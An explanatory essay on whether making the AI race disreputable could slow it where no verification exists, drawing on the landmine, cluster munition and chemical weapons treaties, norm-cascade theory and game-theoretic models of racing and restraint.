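# Delegitimizing the AI race: can stigma slow it where verification is missing?

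## What does it mean to delegitimize a race rather than verify an agreement?

Delegitimization is the effort to make an activity, or the reasons people give for it, publicly unacceptable. Its best-known successes in arms control are the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many smaller explosives over an area. Neither treaty provides for routine inspections of military depots. Instead, campaigners and sympathetic governments made the weapons disreputable, and according to the political scientist Margarita Petrova, the new norms spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them. No international system exists for checking whether companies and governments are holding back on dangerous AI, but some critics of AI development hope the race to build it could become disreputable before one does.

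### The two AI races

Race dynamics arise when each competitor speeds up, or cuts safety, because it expects the others to do so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, lists such "competitive dynamics" among the risks of AI. It applies the term to states as well as developers, both of which become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems when they rush for strategic or economic advantage. Even a cautious company that wants to spend another six months on testing may skip it because it expects its rival to do the same.

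A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes two such races in AI, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, the United States and China. According to the paper, only money and physics constrain either race. The competitors want to lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and some are openly pursuing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

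The race among companies and the race among countries reinforce each other. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The paper finds the same problem among countries, and cites the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that democracies can slow down only so far because they feel they must keep a lead over China. Each company can therefore cite its competitors as a reason not to slow down, and American companies can also cite China. According to the Hoover paper, less breakneck competition between the superpowers would reduce the need for what it calls "mafia-like behavior" by the leading American companies.

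Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about whether speed is the danger. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most valuable tasks. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already makes companies cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, in which states misjudge each other's abilities. On that view, a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. However, the volume's editors point out that competitive pressure may itself make transparency less likely.

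### Reassuring rivals, or making the race less attractive

Verification means that the parties to an agreement check whether the others are complying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains why it can stop a race. Many arms races are trust dilemmas, in which each side would like both to hold back but would rather race than be the only one holding back. If each could see that the other had stopped, both would have reason to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union made this possible in 1987 by letting each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Many advocates of an AI treaty also want verification. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for "real monitoring and enforcement" and cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents.

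Verification is difficult because inspectors see more than they need to check the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who trace many failures of arms control to a trade-off. A state cannot trust an agreement with too little openness, but too much gives away its military secrets, and it may then prefer to keep racing. Both problems are serious for AI. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses overlap so closely that monitors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

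*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", since developers can copy a trained model instantly and train new ones covertly. That is probably too strong. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that states could protect much of their sensitive information with fairly little effort, for example by keeping the computers that train superintelligence apart from those that run military AI. The more immediate obstacle may be political. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states will probably accept lasting restraint only if they are confident that their rivals accept it too. Yet major powers may refuse the intrusive checks that would give them that confidence.

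Verification changes what a competitor believes about its rivals, whereas delegitimization makes racing less appealing. A government that would be ashamed to own a weapon has some reason to give it up even if its neighbour keeps one. Delegitimization still requires information, because people can't condemn a breach they haven't noticed, but it can often work with less than verification needs. Civil-society monitoring, in which non-governmental groups publicly track compliance without any right to inspect, may be enough.

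Chemical and biological weapons carry powerful taboos, and nuclear weapons carry a mixture of stigma and prestige. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* observes that leading in AI brings prestige, and restraint looks like weakness. A campaign against the AI race would have to remove that prestige before it could attach any stigma. The essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* is more hopeful, because it argues that generations of films and novels, from *Frankenstein* onward, have already taught the public to fear artificial minds. On that view, a campaign would only need to connect those fears to real companies.

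### What the stigma attaches to

A campaign has to choose what it wants people to find shameful, and the simplest choice is a thing. The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and an engineer can check whether a mine fits that definition by examining it. The equivalent in AI would be a type of system. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues for banning superintelligent AI, which it describes as vastly more capable than humans in every domain and able to evade human control. But developers can fully measure those capabilities only after they have built the system.

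Chemicals may be a closer parallel than mines, since most of them also have innocent uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owner intends them for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and holds them in types and quantities that fit those purposes.

Stigma can also fall on an activity. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 condemned the use of gas in war but left states free to make and store it. The Mine Ban Treaty also bans developing, producing and stockpiling mines. This difference matters for AI because people who fear superintelligence mostly expect the danger to begin once somebody has built it. A norm against misuse alone would come too late for them, so they need development itself to become disreputable.

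The remaining target is a justification, the claim that "we must win". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the idea that countries gain by sacrificing regulation to the race. It argues that technology companies amplify fears of foreign competition to keep regulators away, and that talk of an arms race is self-fulfilling because it justifies behaviour that makes rivals insecure. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes the same spiral among heads of state, who reason that a power lagging in AI will soon lose its rank. Vladimir Putin has predicted that whoever leads in AI will dominate the global order.

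Attacking the justification is practical because campaigners don't first have to agree on what superintelligence is. But it also constrains governments the least, since a government can drop the word "race" from its speeches without changing its budget.

### Norms, stigma and taboos

Much of the vocabulary for studying such campaigns comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). It defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", or more loosely, a shared expectation of how such actors should behave. Stigma is the loss of standing suffered by those who do or own something that others condemn. Finnemore and Sikkink treat it as one sign that somebody has broken a norm. A taboo is a norm so strong that actors hardly consider breaking it, whatever the gain.

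A norm can exist while important actors break it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American officials explaining why their country had to keep using landmines in Korea. The officials would have had nothing to explain if no norm had been forming. Similarly, if an AI company feels obliged to explain why it cannot slow down, that is weak evidence that people think it should.

They also warn that a new norm always has to compete with older ideas of proper conduct, which may not be admirable. Slavery, for example, also rested on norms. In the AI race, the older idea is that a responsible government keeps its country ahead.

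In their account, a norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about how their community should behave, name a problem and persuade some governments to act on it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, did this for wounded soldiers and the medics who treat them, which led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If enough states follow, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which many states adopt it quickly because others have, often with no pressure from their own citizens. Their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. The last stage, where taboos belong, is internalization. Compliance becomes almost automatic and people stop arguing about the norm, as they have about whether women should vote.

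Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty states adopted it in the eighty-two years between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on landmines grew much faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 signed the treaty that December, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count.

They conclude from cases like these that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted them. It also matters which states adopt them, and they call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. The norm against landmines kept spreading even though the United States refused the treaty, but a norm against racing to superintelligence would be much weaker if either the United States or China refused it, because nearly all frontier development takes place in those two countries.

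Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that the model is limited as a guide to the future. Scholars had no theory of why norms tip and could not specify beforehand when or where they would. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement against alcohol was powerful, and many of its organizers also campaigned against slavery or for women's suffrage, yet it failed to reach a critical mass.

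### How five weapons treaties check compliance

The main treaties against chemical, biological and indiscriminate conventional weapons differ greatly in how far they let members check on one another.

| Treaty | Date | What it bans | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Using chemical and biological weapons in war | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Developing, producing, acquiring and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons | Consultation; complaints to the UN Security Council |
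| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons | Declarations; routine inspections; challenge inspections on request |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | Developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel mines | Annual self-reports; requests for clarification; fact-finding missions after a majority vote |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | Developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using cluster munitions | Annual self-reports; requests for clarification |

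Only the chemical convention has routine inspections. The Geneva Protocol appeals directly to reputation, describing gas warfare as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world". It is barely a page long, has no verification clause, and bound each state only toward others that had ratified it.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Under Article V they agree to consult one another about problems, and under Article VI they may ask the Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, though any permanent member can veto an investigation. Neither procedure screens out dishonest complaints. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, describes how Russia used both after invading Ukraine in 2022 to press false claims about American-funded laboratories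 there. The convention has no inspectorate that could have checked those claims.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state must declare its weapons and production facilities within 30 days of joining. Article IV then opens every storage and destruction site to "systematic verification through on-site inspection", according to the text published by the OPCW, the treaty's inspection body. The checks also cover declared facilities in the civilian chemical industry, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. A member that still has doubts may demand a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory under Article IX.

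The Mine Ban Treaty also provides for visits, but they generally need a vote to go ahead. A chemical weapons challenge inspection, by contrast, goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organization's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under Article 8 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a member that doubts another's compliance first writes to it, and the suspected member has 28 days to answer. The matter can then go to a meeting of the members. A mission of up to nine experts goes only if a majority at that meeting votes for it or the suspected state invites one. Otherwise the treaty relies on members' annual reports about themselves. The Convention on Cluster Munitions keeps the self-reports and the letters but not the missions, though its members may agree on further procedures.

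The ban on chemical weapons rested on stigma alone under the Geneva Protocol, and people sometimes still describe it that way. But since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, its members have been subject to some of the strongest inspections in arms control. The chemical case therefore shows stigma both with and without verification.

### Three jobs that stigma might do

The most ambitious hope for AI is that delegitimization could replace verification. Competitors would then have to hold back, even when they felt threatened, without being able to see whether the others were doing the same. A more modest hope is that delegitimization could stand in for verification temporarily, while engineers and diplomats worked out how to check an agreement. The stigma would then need to last only until they had finished.

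Delegitimizing the AI race might also lead governments to accept inspections that they now refuse. The history of chemical weapons gives this some support. The Chemical Weapons Convention came sixty-eight years after the Geneva Protocol, and its preamble recalls the protocol and the UN's repeated condemnations of those who violated the protocol's principles. Finnemore and Sikkink note that once states had written the norms against chemical and biological weapons into international rules, they could coordinate an invasive inspection regime in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. According to *The Closing Window*, world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification of AI today, but may become more willing if they come to believe that the alternative is a race to catastrophe.

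## When would stigma change a competitor's decision to race?

Stigma gives a competitor one more thing to lose by racing. Whether this deters the competitor depends on how much it hopes to gain and what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out how large the loss would have to be.

### A worked example

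In an example with made-up numbers, two AI developers must each decide whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will choose. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets only 1, because they take more risks and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets −2.

Without stigma, racing is "dominant", meaning it is the better choice whatever the other developer does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 instead of −2. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

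Now suppose racing has become disreputable. A developer that races loses k in standing if others notice the racing and trace it to that developer, which happens with probability q. Its expected loss is therefore qk.

| A developer's payoff | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | 3 | −2 |
| Racing | 4 − qk | 1 − qk |

If the rival holds back, restraint is now better when 3 > 4 − qk, so qk must exceed 1. If the rival races, restraint is better when −2 > 1 − qk, so qk must exceed 3. Racing therefore still dominates when qk is below 1, and the stigma changes nobody's decision. When qk is above 3, restraint dominates, and each developer would hold back even if it knew that the other was racing.

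When qk is between 1 and 3, each developer does best by copying the other. Both racing and both holding back are then equilibria, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. *The Manhattan Trap* describes this trust dilemma, in which the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its average payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) from restraint and 4p + (1 − p) − qk from racing. Restraint is better if p is greater than (3 − qk)/2. This threshold is 50% at qk = 2 and 25% at qk = 2.5.

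Stigma can therefore make up for some missing trust. When expected stigma (qk) is 1.1, a developer would have to be 95% sure that its rival won't race, and probably only inspections could make it that confident. Each additional 0.2 of expected stigma lowers the confidence it needs by ten percentage points. Prestige raises the thresholds. If leading in AI brings prestige worth 1 to anyone who races, they go from 1 and 3 to 2 and 4.

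The example also assumes that both developers would rather hold back together than race together, which may not be true of some competitors. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely get 2 each per round, while two who both develop it safely get only 1 each. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Over the whole race, the players do better by both playing safe only if the risk that unsafe play can build up exceeds about 13%. Stigma could still work if it imposed an expected loss of more than 1.4 per round on unsafe play, which would make safe play the better choice in every round. But it would force the players to give up something they both wanted, so they would have good reason to resist the campaign together.

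### Detection, safety in numbers and unequal shame

Because q and k multiply, severe stigma has little effect if racing is rarely detected. With k = 20 and a 4% chance of detection, qk is 0.8 and racing still dominates. A milder stigma of k = 5 with a 50% chance of detection gives a qk of 2.5. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* describes the same weakness in informal punishment generally: if many people have to learn of a violation before the punishment works, there may be no punishment.

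The exception is a norm that the developer's own staff and leaders share. They always know what they are doing, so q is 1 for the part of the stigma that consists of thinking badly of themselves. This is one reason a taboo can hold where ordinary disapproval fails.

The example treats k as fixed, but it probably shrinks as more competitors race. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, model people who judge each other's character by their actions. In their model, stigma is greatest when nearly everyone behaves well, because a violator then stands out. Social pressure is weakest when good and bad behaviour are both common. Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1996), in *Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting*, similarly assume that people feel the norm of living off one's own work more intensely the more others keep it. They show that a society can then settle into more than one stable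 pattern.

This could mean that the two developers keep racing despite a stigma that would otherwise have stopped them. Suppose the chance of being caught, q, is 0.5 and a lone racer loses 8 in standing if caught. The expected loss of 4 is more than enough to deter it. But if the loss in standing, k, falls to 4 when both race, because each can point to the other, then racing against a racing rival brings 1 − 2, or −1, while holding back still brings −2. Two developers that were already racing would continue, each with a payoff of −1 instead of the 1 it received before the campaign.

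But in Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who behave well when hardly anyone else does win honour. In the example just given, the race would end if a developer that held back alone won honour worth more than 1, so campaigners have some reason to praise those who stop as well as shame those who don't. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that pressure can also build on itself. She gives the example of norms about acceptable speech. People who fail to condemn an offender risk condemnation themselves, so such a norm can last even if few of them accept the reasons for it.

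Competitors may also differ in how much stigma affects them. Suppose that q is 0.5 for both developers, but if detected, one would lose 8 in standing and the other only 0.5. The expected losses are 4 and 0.25, so only the more sensitive developer stops. It gets −2 instead of the 1 it would have had without the campaign, while its rival gets 3.75, up from 1. Perfect detection would not stop the rival, because with q at 1 it would lose only 0.5.

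Grace reports this objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worries that criticism will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful AI companies and let reckless ones win the race. The objection is serious if companies or countries are unequally exposed to critics, as American and Chinese developers probably are. Still, the race might slow down if the leading developer stopped, since the other would have no leader to chase and copy. In the example, once the sensitive developer has stopped for good, a modest k of just over 2 would be enough to stop its less sensitive rival too.

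### Changing beliefs about the prize

In the argument so far, stigma adds a penalty for racing but leaves the gains unchanged. A campaign could instead try to convince competitors that the gains are smaller than they think, or the dangers greater. A successful attack on the claim "we must win" would do this. This approach has the advantage of not depending on detection, because a government that thinks racing may destroy its own country has a reason to stop even if nobody is watching.

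Mathematical models of how such beliefs drive an AI race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting safety helps a team win but makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

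The chance of disaster depends heavily on enmity. If two teams have e = 1, capabilities that could each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and no knowledge of their own or each other's capability, the formulas put the chance of disaster at 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity it is zero, because neither team thinks beating the other is worth any risk. Persuading competitors that they could live with a rival's success might therefore lower the chance of disaster as much as making them ashamed to race.

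Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Detection helps in the stigma example because it shows people whether a developer is racing, which is different from showing rivals how far it has got. But monitors might find it hard to reveal one without the other, because the size of a training run, for example, is evidence of both.

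### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is never worse than a sufficiently hated rival's success. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be much worse. They ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest, setting aside concern for the rest of the world.

Their model has two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses runs no risk of losing control itself but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If either state loses control, both suffer a loss of C. The model also includes the size of the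 frontrunner's lead and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. The greater the uncertainty, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's chances of winning.

For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas give thresholds much like those in the stigma example. If C is below about 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". If C is above about 8.9, both pause whatever the other does, which they call "Safe Harmony". If C is between those values, each state would pause if it were confident that the other would, which they call "Trust".

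The middle range is wide because both states face the risk of catastrophe even if only one races. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, so racing raises the risk from zero to about 12%. If the rival is already racing, pausing lowers the risk only from 15% to 12% and cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a much stronger reason not to start a race than to leave one.

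These thresholds depend on beliefs about the prize. If W falls to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. At W = 0.3, each state would pause if the other did, even if losing control did it no harm beyond the loss of the prize. Doubt about the technology may matter even more. With W back at 1 and σ doubled to 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2, because rushing now gives a state only a 68% chance of beating a pausing rival. Persuading governments that nobody knows how to build superintelligence could therefore discourage racing without any moral argument.

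A large lead causes the same problem as unequal shame. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, it should pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if the laggard races. The laggard should keep racing against a paused frontrunner until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the frontrunner pauses, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

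The model shows that a moratorium can serve a state's interest, which critics of moratoriums often deny, but it probably understates how hard one would be. When two states pause in the model, one of them still wins superintelligence, only more slowly and in perfect safety. A lasting ban would offer them less, so sustaining it would take more fear. Roussel and colleagues also list as simplifications that states choose only once, each act as a single decision-maker, and stop competing as soon as one wins. The researchers expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which a pause is rational.

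In practice, leaders' decisions depend on the downsides they perceive in racing, which Roussel and colleagues argue are growing. Most of their evidence from governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including the Bletchley Declaration, in which twenty-eight countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In a companion essay, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), they acknowledge that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the downsides. They add that even if this changed, problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause.

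Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are less hopeful about what fear alone can do. In their basic model, a country that accelerates while the other does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the payoff for reaching AGI first, B is the payoff for coming second, and x is the chance that the slower country wins anyway. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is smaller than the gain, but mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when c is larger. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because a country whose rival has accelerated bears the cost whatever it does.

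Unlike this shared loss, stigma is something a country can escape by holding back. If stigma were added to the model, an expected loss of standing greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) would make restraint the better choice even against an accelerating rival. Fear and stigma may therefore work best together, since fear could make joint restraint attractive and stigma could give competitors a reason to leave a race that has already begun.

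Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds and ends when somebody builds AGI. If one country accelerates, the others can then punish it by accelerating too. That threat can keep countries from racing if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and countries gain more in the meantime from steady development than from a mutual race. The threat weakens as AGI approaches, because there may be no later round to retaliate in. A campaign that depends on the fear of retaliation would therefore work better if it started early.

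### Is the contest an arms race at all?

Grace argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, meaning that going fast is not clearly in a competitor's interest. In her simple version of an arms race, a side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side with more weapons than the other takes 10 from it. Each side is better off building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that everybody loses 10 if anyone builds. Otherwise, a lone builder still takes 10 from its rival. Building alone now brings −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 each side gets if nobody builds. If the rival builds, building too brings −6 on average, which is better than the −10 from staying out. So each side should again do what the other does.

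With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of doom is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up to show that different plausible assumptions lead to different games, so nobody should take the arms race for granted. In a more detailed model, she gives misaligned AI only a 7% chance of causing doom and assumes that the opponent is racing as fast as it can. Putting everything into safety is still best, because half of that work also makes the opponent's AI safer. That result depends heavily on the opponent using the research, which a hostile rival might not do.

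*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, turns the argument into a rule of thumb. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. The essay says each side would still need assurance that the other was complying.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that companies which say they are racing may be mistaken about being in a race, though many people find this hard to believe. She pictures cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this is not a good reason to join in.

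Commenters on *AI as a Trojan horse race* object that if a rival's AI is misaligned, everyone suffers, and if it works, the rival wins and the losers are at its mercy. This objection rests on the belief that the winner may gain a lasting monopoly. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the assumption that whoever first reaches AGI can lock in the advantage forever, perhaps by using a self-improving system to cripple rivals who are only slightly behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of it as enough for "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *Against racing to AGI* quotes as a leading advocate of racing, writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

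This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a country can protect itself by staying out. It also makes fear less persuasive in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where C is measured against the value of victory. Someone who thinks the winner will shape the whole future may doubt that even extinction is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But the reply justifies racing only if the rival will race whatever happens. If the rival might stop, the prospect of a monopoly is just as good a reason to stop everybody. One of the commenters concludes that a rational player should either play as hard as possible or find a way to end the game. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that if a technology is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, the race to build it is also more likely to end in a great-power war or a loss of control.

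Winning the race may not bring a monopoly. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has it. If AI is like electricity in this way, the winner's advantage is small and there is little reason to rush. But people who believe this may also see little to fear in AI, and then they have no strong reason to condemn those who build it.

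Changing beliefs about what a country stands to win may also have little effect on the people who run the companies. Grace wrote in a TIME essay that most people may hardly care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a lot. One commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* adds that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see speed as a matter of personal survival. Such people might keep racing even if they agreed their country had nothing to gain. Stigma might still influence some of them, because it can take away the admiration they are racing for.

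## How did campaigners get landmines banned without the great powers?

The campaign against landmines made a weapon shameful, and it also persuaded many governments that they needed the weapon less than they had thought. For most of the twentieth century, armies laid anti-personnel mines to protect a position or steer attackers into their line of fire, and few people outside the military paid much attention. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, notes that as late as 1994 every state still considered them legal. Yet in December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty giving them up, though the United States, Russia and China did not. (Counts of the first signatories differ slightly, which is why Finnemore and Sikkink's figure is 124.)

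### From field clinics to a treaty

The way armies used mines changed long before attitudes did. Rutherford dates the change to the Vietnam War, after which poorly trained forces in long civil wars increasingly scattered mines where civilians lived and farmed. In the 1970s the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argued that mines caused unnecessary suffering and harmed soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Governments responded in 1980 with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricted mines only lightly. Jody Williams, who coordinated the later campaign for a ban, points out in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that the convention left commanders to interpret the rules in the heat of battle, when "the laws of war do not exactly come to mind".

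Much of the pressure for the ban came from people who treated the injured. Red Cross surgeons described mine injuries in medical journals, and several charities had seen the same injuries in their clinics. *The Landmine Ban and NGOs* (Rutherford, 1999) cites a Red Cross estimate that one Cambodian in 236 was an amputee, compared with one American in 22,000. In October 1992 six organizations, including Handicap International, Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, jointly called for an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. The six became the steering committee of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

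The campaigners' timing was fortunate. Williams recalls that once the threat of nuclear war had receded, people began to look at how armies had actually fought during the Cold War. A Canadian official who worked on the treaty said arms control negotiators had little else to distract them.

Campaigners first tried to get a ban through the 1980 convention, whose members began a review in Vienna in September 1995 and finished it in Geneva in May 1996. The members worked by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. They tightened the rules on mines but left them legal. Belgium had already passed the first national ban in March 1995. The review also brought together frustrated governments that were sympathetic to a ban, and from January 1996 they met to discuss alternatives. When the review ended, Canada announced its own meeting.

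At that meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban that nobody had yet negotiated. Canada became the campaign's champion state, the government that leads the effort for a ban and hosts its negotiations. Opponents could stay away from the talks, but they could no longer stop the others. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, notes that the invitation made governments commit publicly to a clear choice, and that each preparatory meeting attracted dozens of new participants. By mid-1997, 97 states had signed a declaration in Brussels promising to finish the treaty that year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, the signatories included 13 of NATO's 16 members, the main European mine producers and most of the countries with serious mine problems.

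The United States largely ignored these meetings until the final drafting session, in Oslo in September 1997. It then proposed five amendments, including an exemption for Korea, and said it would sign only if the other governments accepted all five. They refused, which kept exceptions out of the treaty but left the world's strongest military power outside it. They could accept its absence because clearing and banning mines in Angola or Cambodia would save lives there whatever the United States did.

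The treaty requires members to destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten. It took effect on 1 March 1999, sooner after its signing than any earlier major international agreement, according to Rutherford. Williams regretted some of its gaps. For example, members may keep mines for training, and no rules apply directly to rebel groups.

Groves and Bromund (2010), in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, argue that the process undermined responsible diplomacy and national sovereignty, and that the ban would make it much harder for the United States to defend itself and South Korea. But the process was less new than either its supporters or its critics suggested. Casey-Maslen, a scholar of arms control law, observes that in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, groups of willing states generally made weapons treaties without waiting for every state to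 agree.

### Four ways of changing what governments wanted

The best-known explanation of the campaign's success is *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price. Scholars had mostly studied activists' influence on matters such as human rights and the environment, but weapons are a harder case because governments closely guard their control over security. Price argues that campaigners taught states to see their own interests differently, and he identifies four techniques they used.

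Campaigners first made landmines an issue for governments that had not seen them as one, mainly by spreading information. They encouraged journalists to report on victims and sent photography exhibitions on tour. In 1997 a group of them travelled 7,500 miles across the United States in five weeks and gave more than 1,000 presentations. Some of the statistics in circulation were unreliable. Rutherford puts the toll at more than 26,000 people a year in one paper and at more than 24,000 deaths a year in another, and the second figure probably includes injuries as well as deaths. The unreliable statistics do not seem to have hurt the campaign, perhaps because nobody seriously disputed that the harm was large.

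Campaigners also built networks. By the end of 1997 the original six organizations had grown to about a thousand in sixty countries, so that many governments faced pressure from their own citizens as well as from foreigners. Rutherford found that the campaign relied mostly on telephones and fax machines, although people sometimes credit the internet for its growth. It had no web pages until March 1996. Bobby Mueller, one of its founders, credited the treaty to political strength and money rather than e-mail. The network also reached into governments. Robert Lawson, a leading Canadian negotiator, considered the campaigners critical to the treaty's success.

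Price's third technique is grafting, which means attaching a new prohibition to an older one that people already accept. The laws of war already required armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Campaigners argued that a mine can never do this, because whoever steps on it sets it off. They therefore only had to show that an existing principle covered mines, rather than win support for a new one.

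American officials said that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, had not caused the humanitarian crisis. On that view, the old principle condemned only long-lasting mines. Campaigners wanted both kinds banned, since even a short-lived mine explodes whether a soldier or a civilian steps on it. With a total ban, there would also be no need to check how reliably a government's mines switched themselves off.

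The last technique was to reverse the burden of proof. Critics of an established weapon normally have to show that it does more harm than good. Campaigners instead pressed governments to explain in public why they needed mines, a method Price calls Socratic for its persistent questioning. In 1996 the Red Cross published a military study of past wars, which found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had affected their outcomes. Governments that wanted to keep the weapon now had to find examples of their own, and Rutherford lists their "incoherent arguments" among the things that moved the debate. The United States argued fairly coherently that it needed mines to defend South Korea, but relying so heavily on one place made mines harder to justify anywhere else.

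According to Price, these techniques changed policy in two ways. Some leaders found the arguments convincing and became advocates. Others followed those leaders for the sake of their image, as in the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. Governments that join for that reason may be less committed when circumstances change, which may help explain why some members have since left the treaty.

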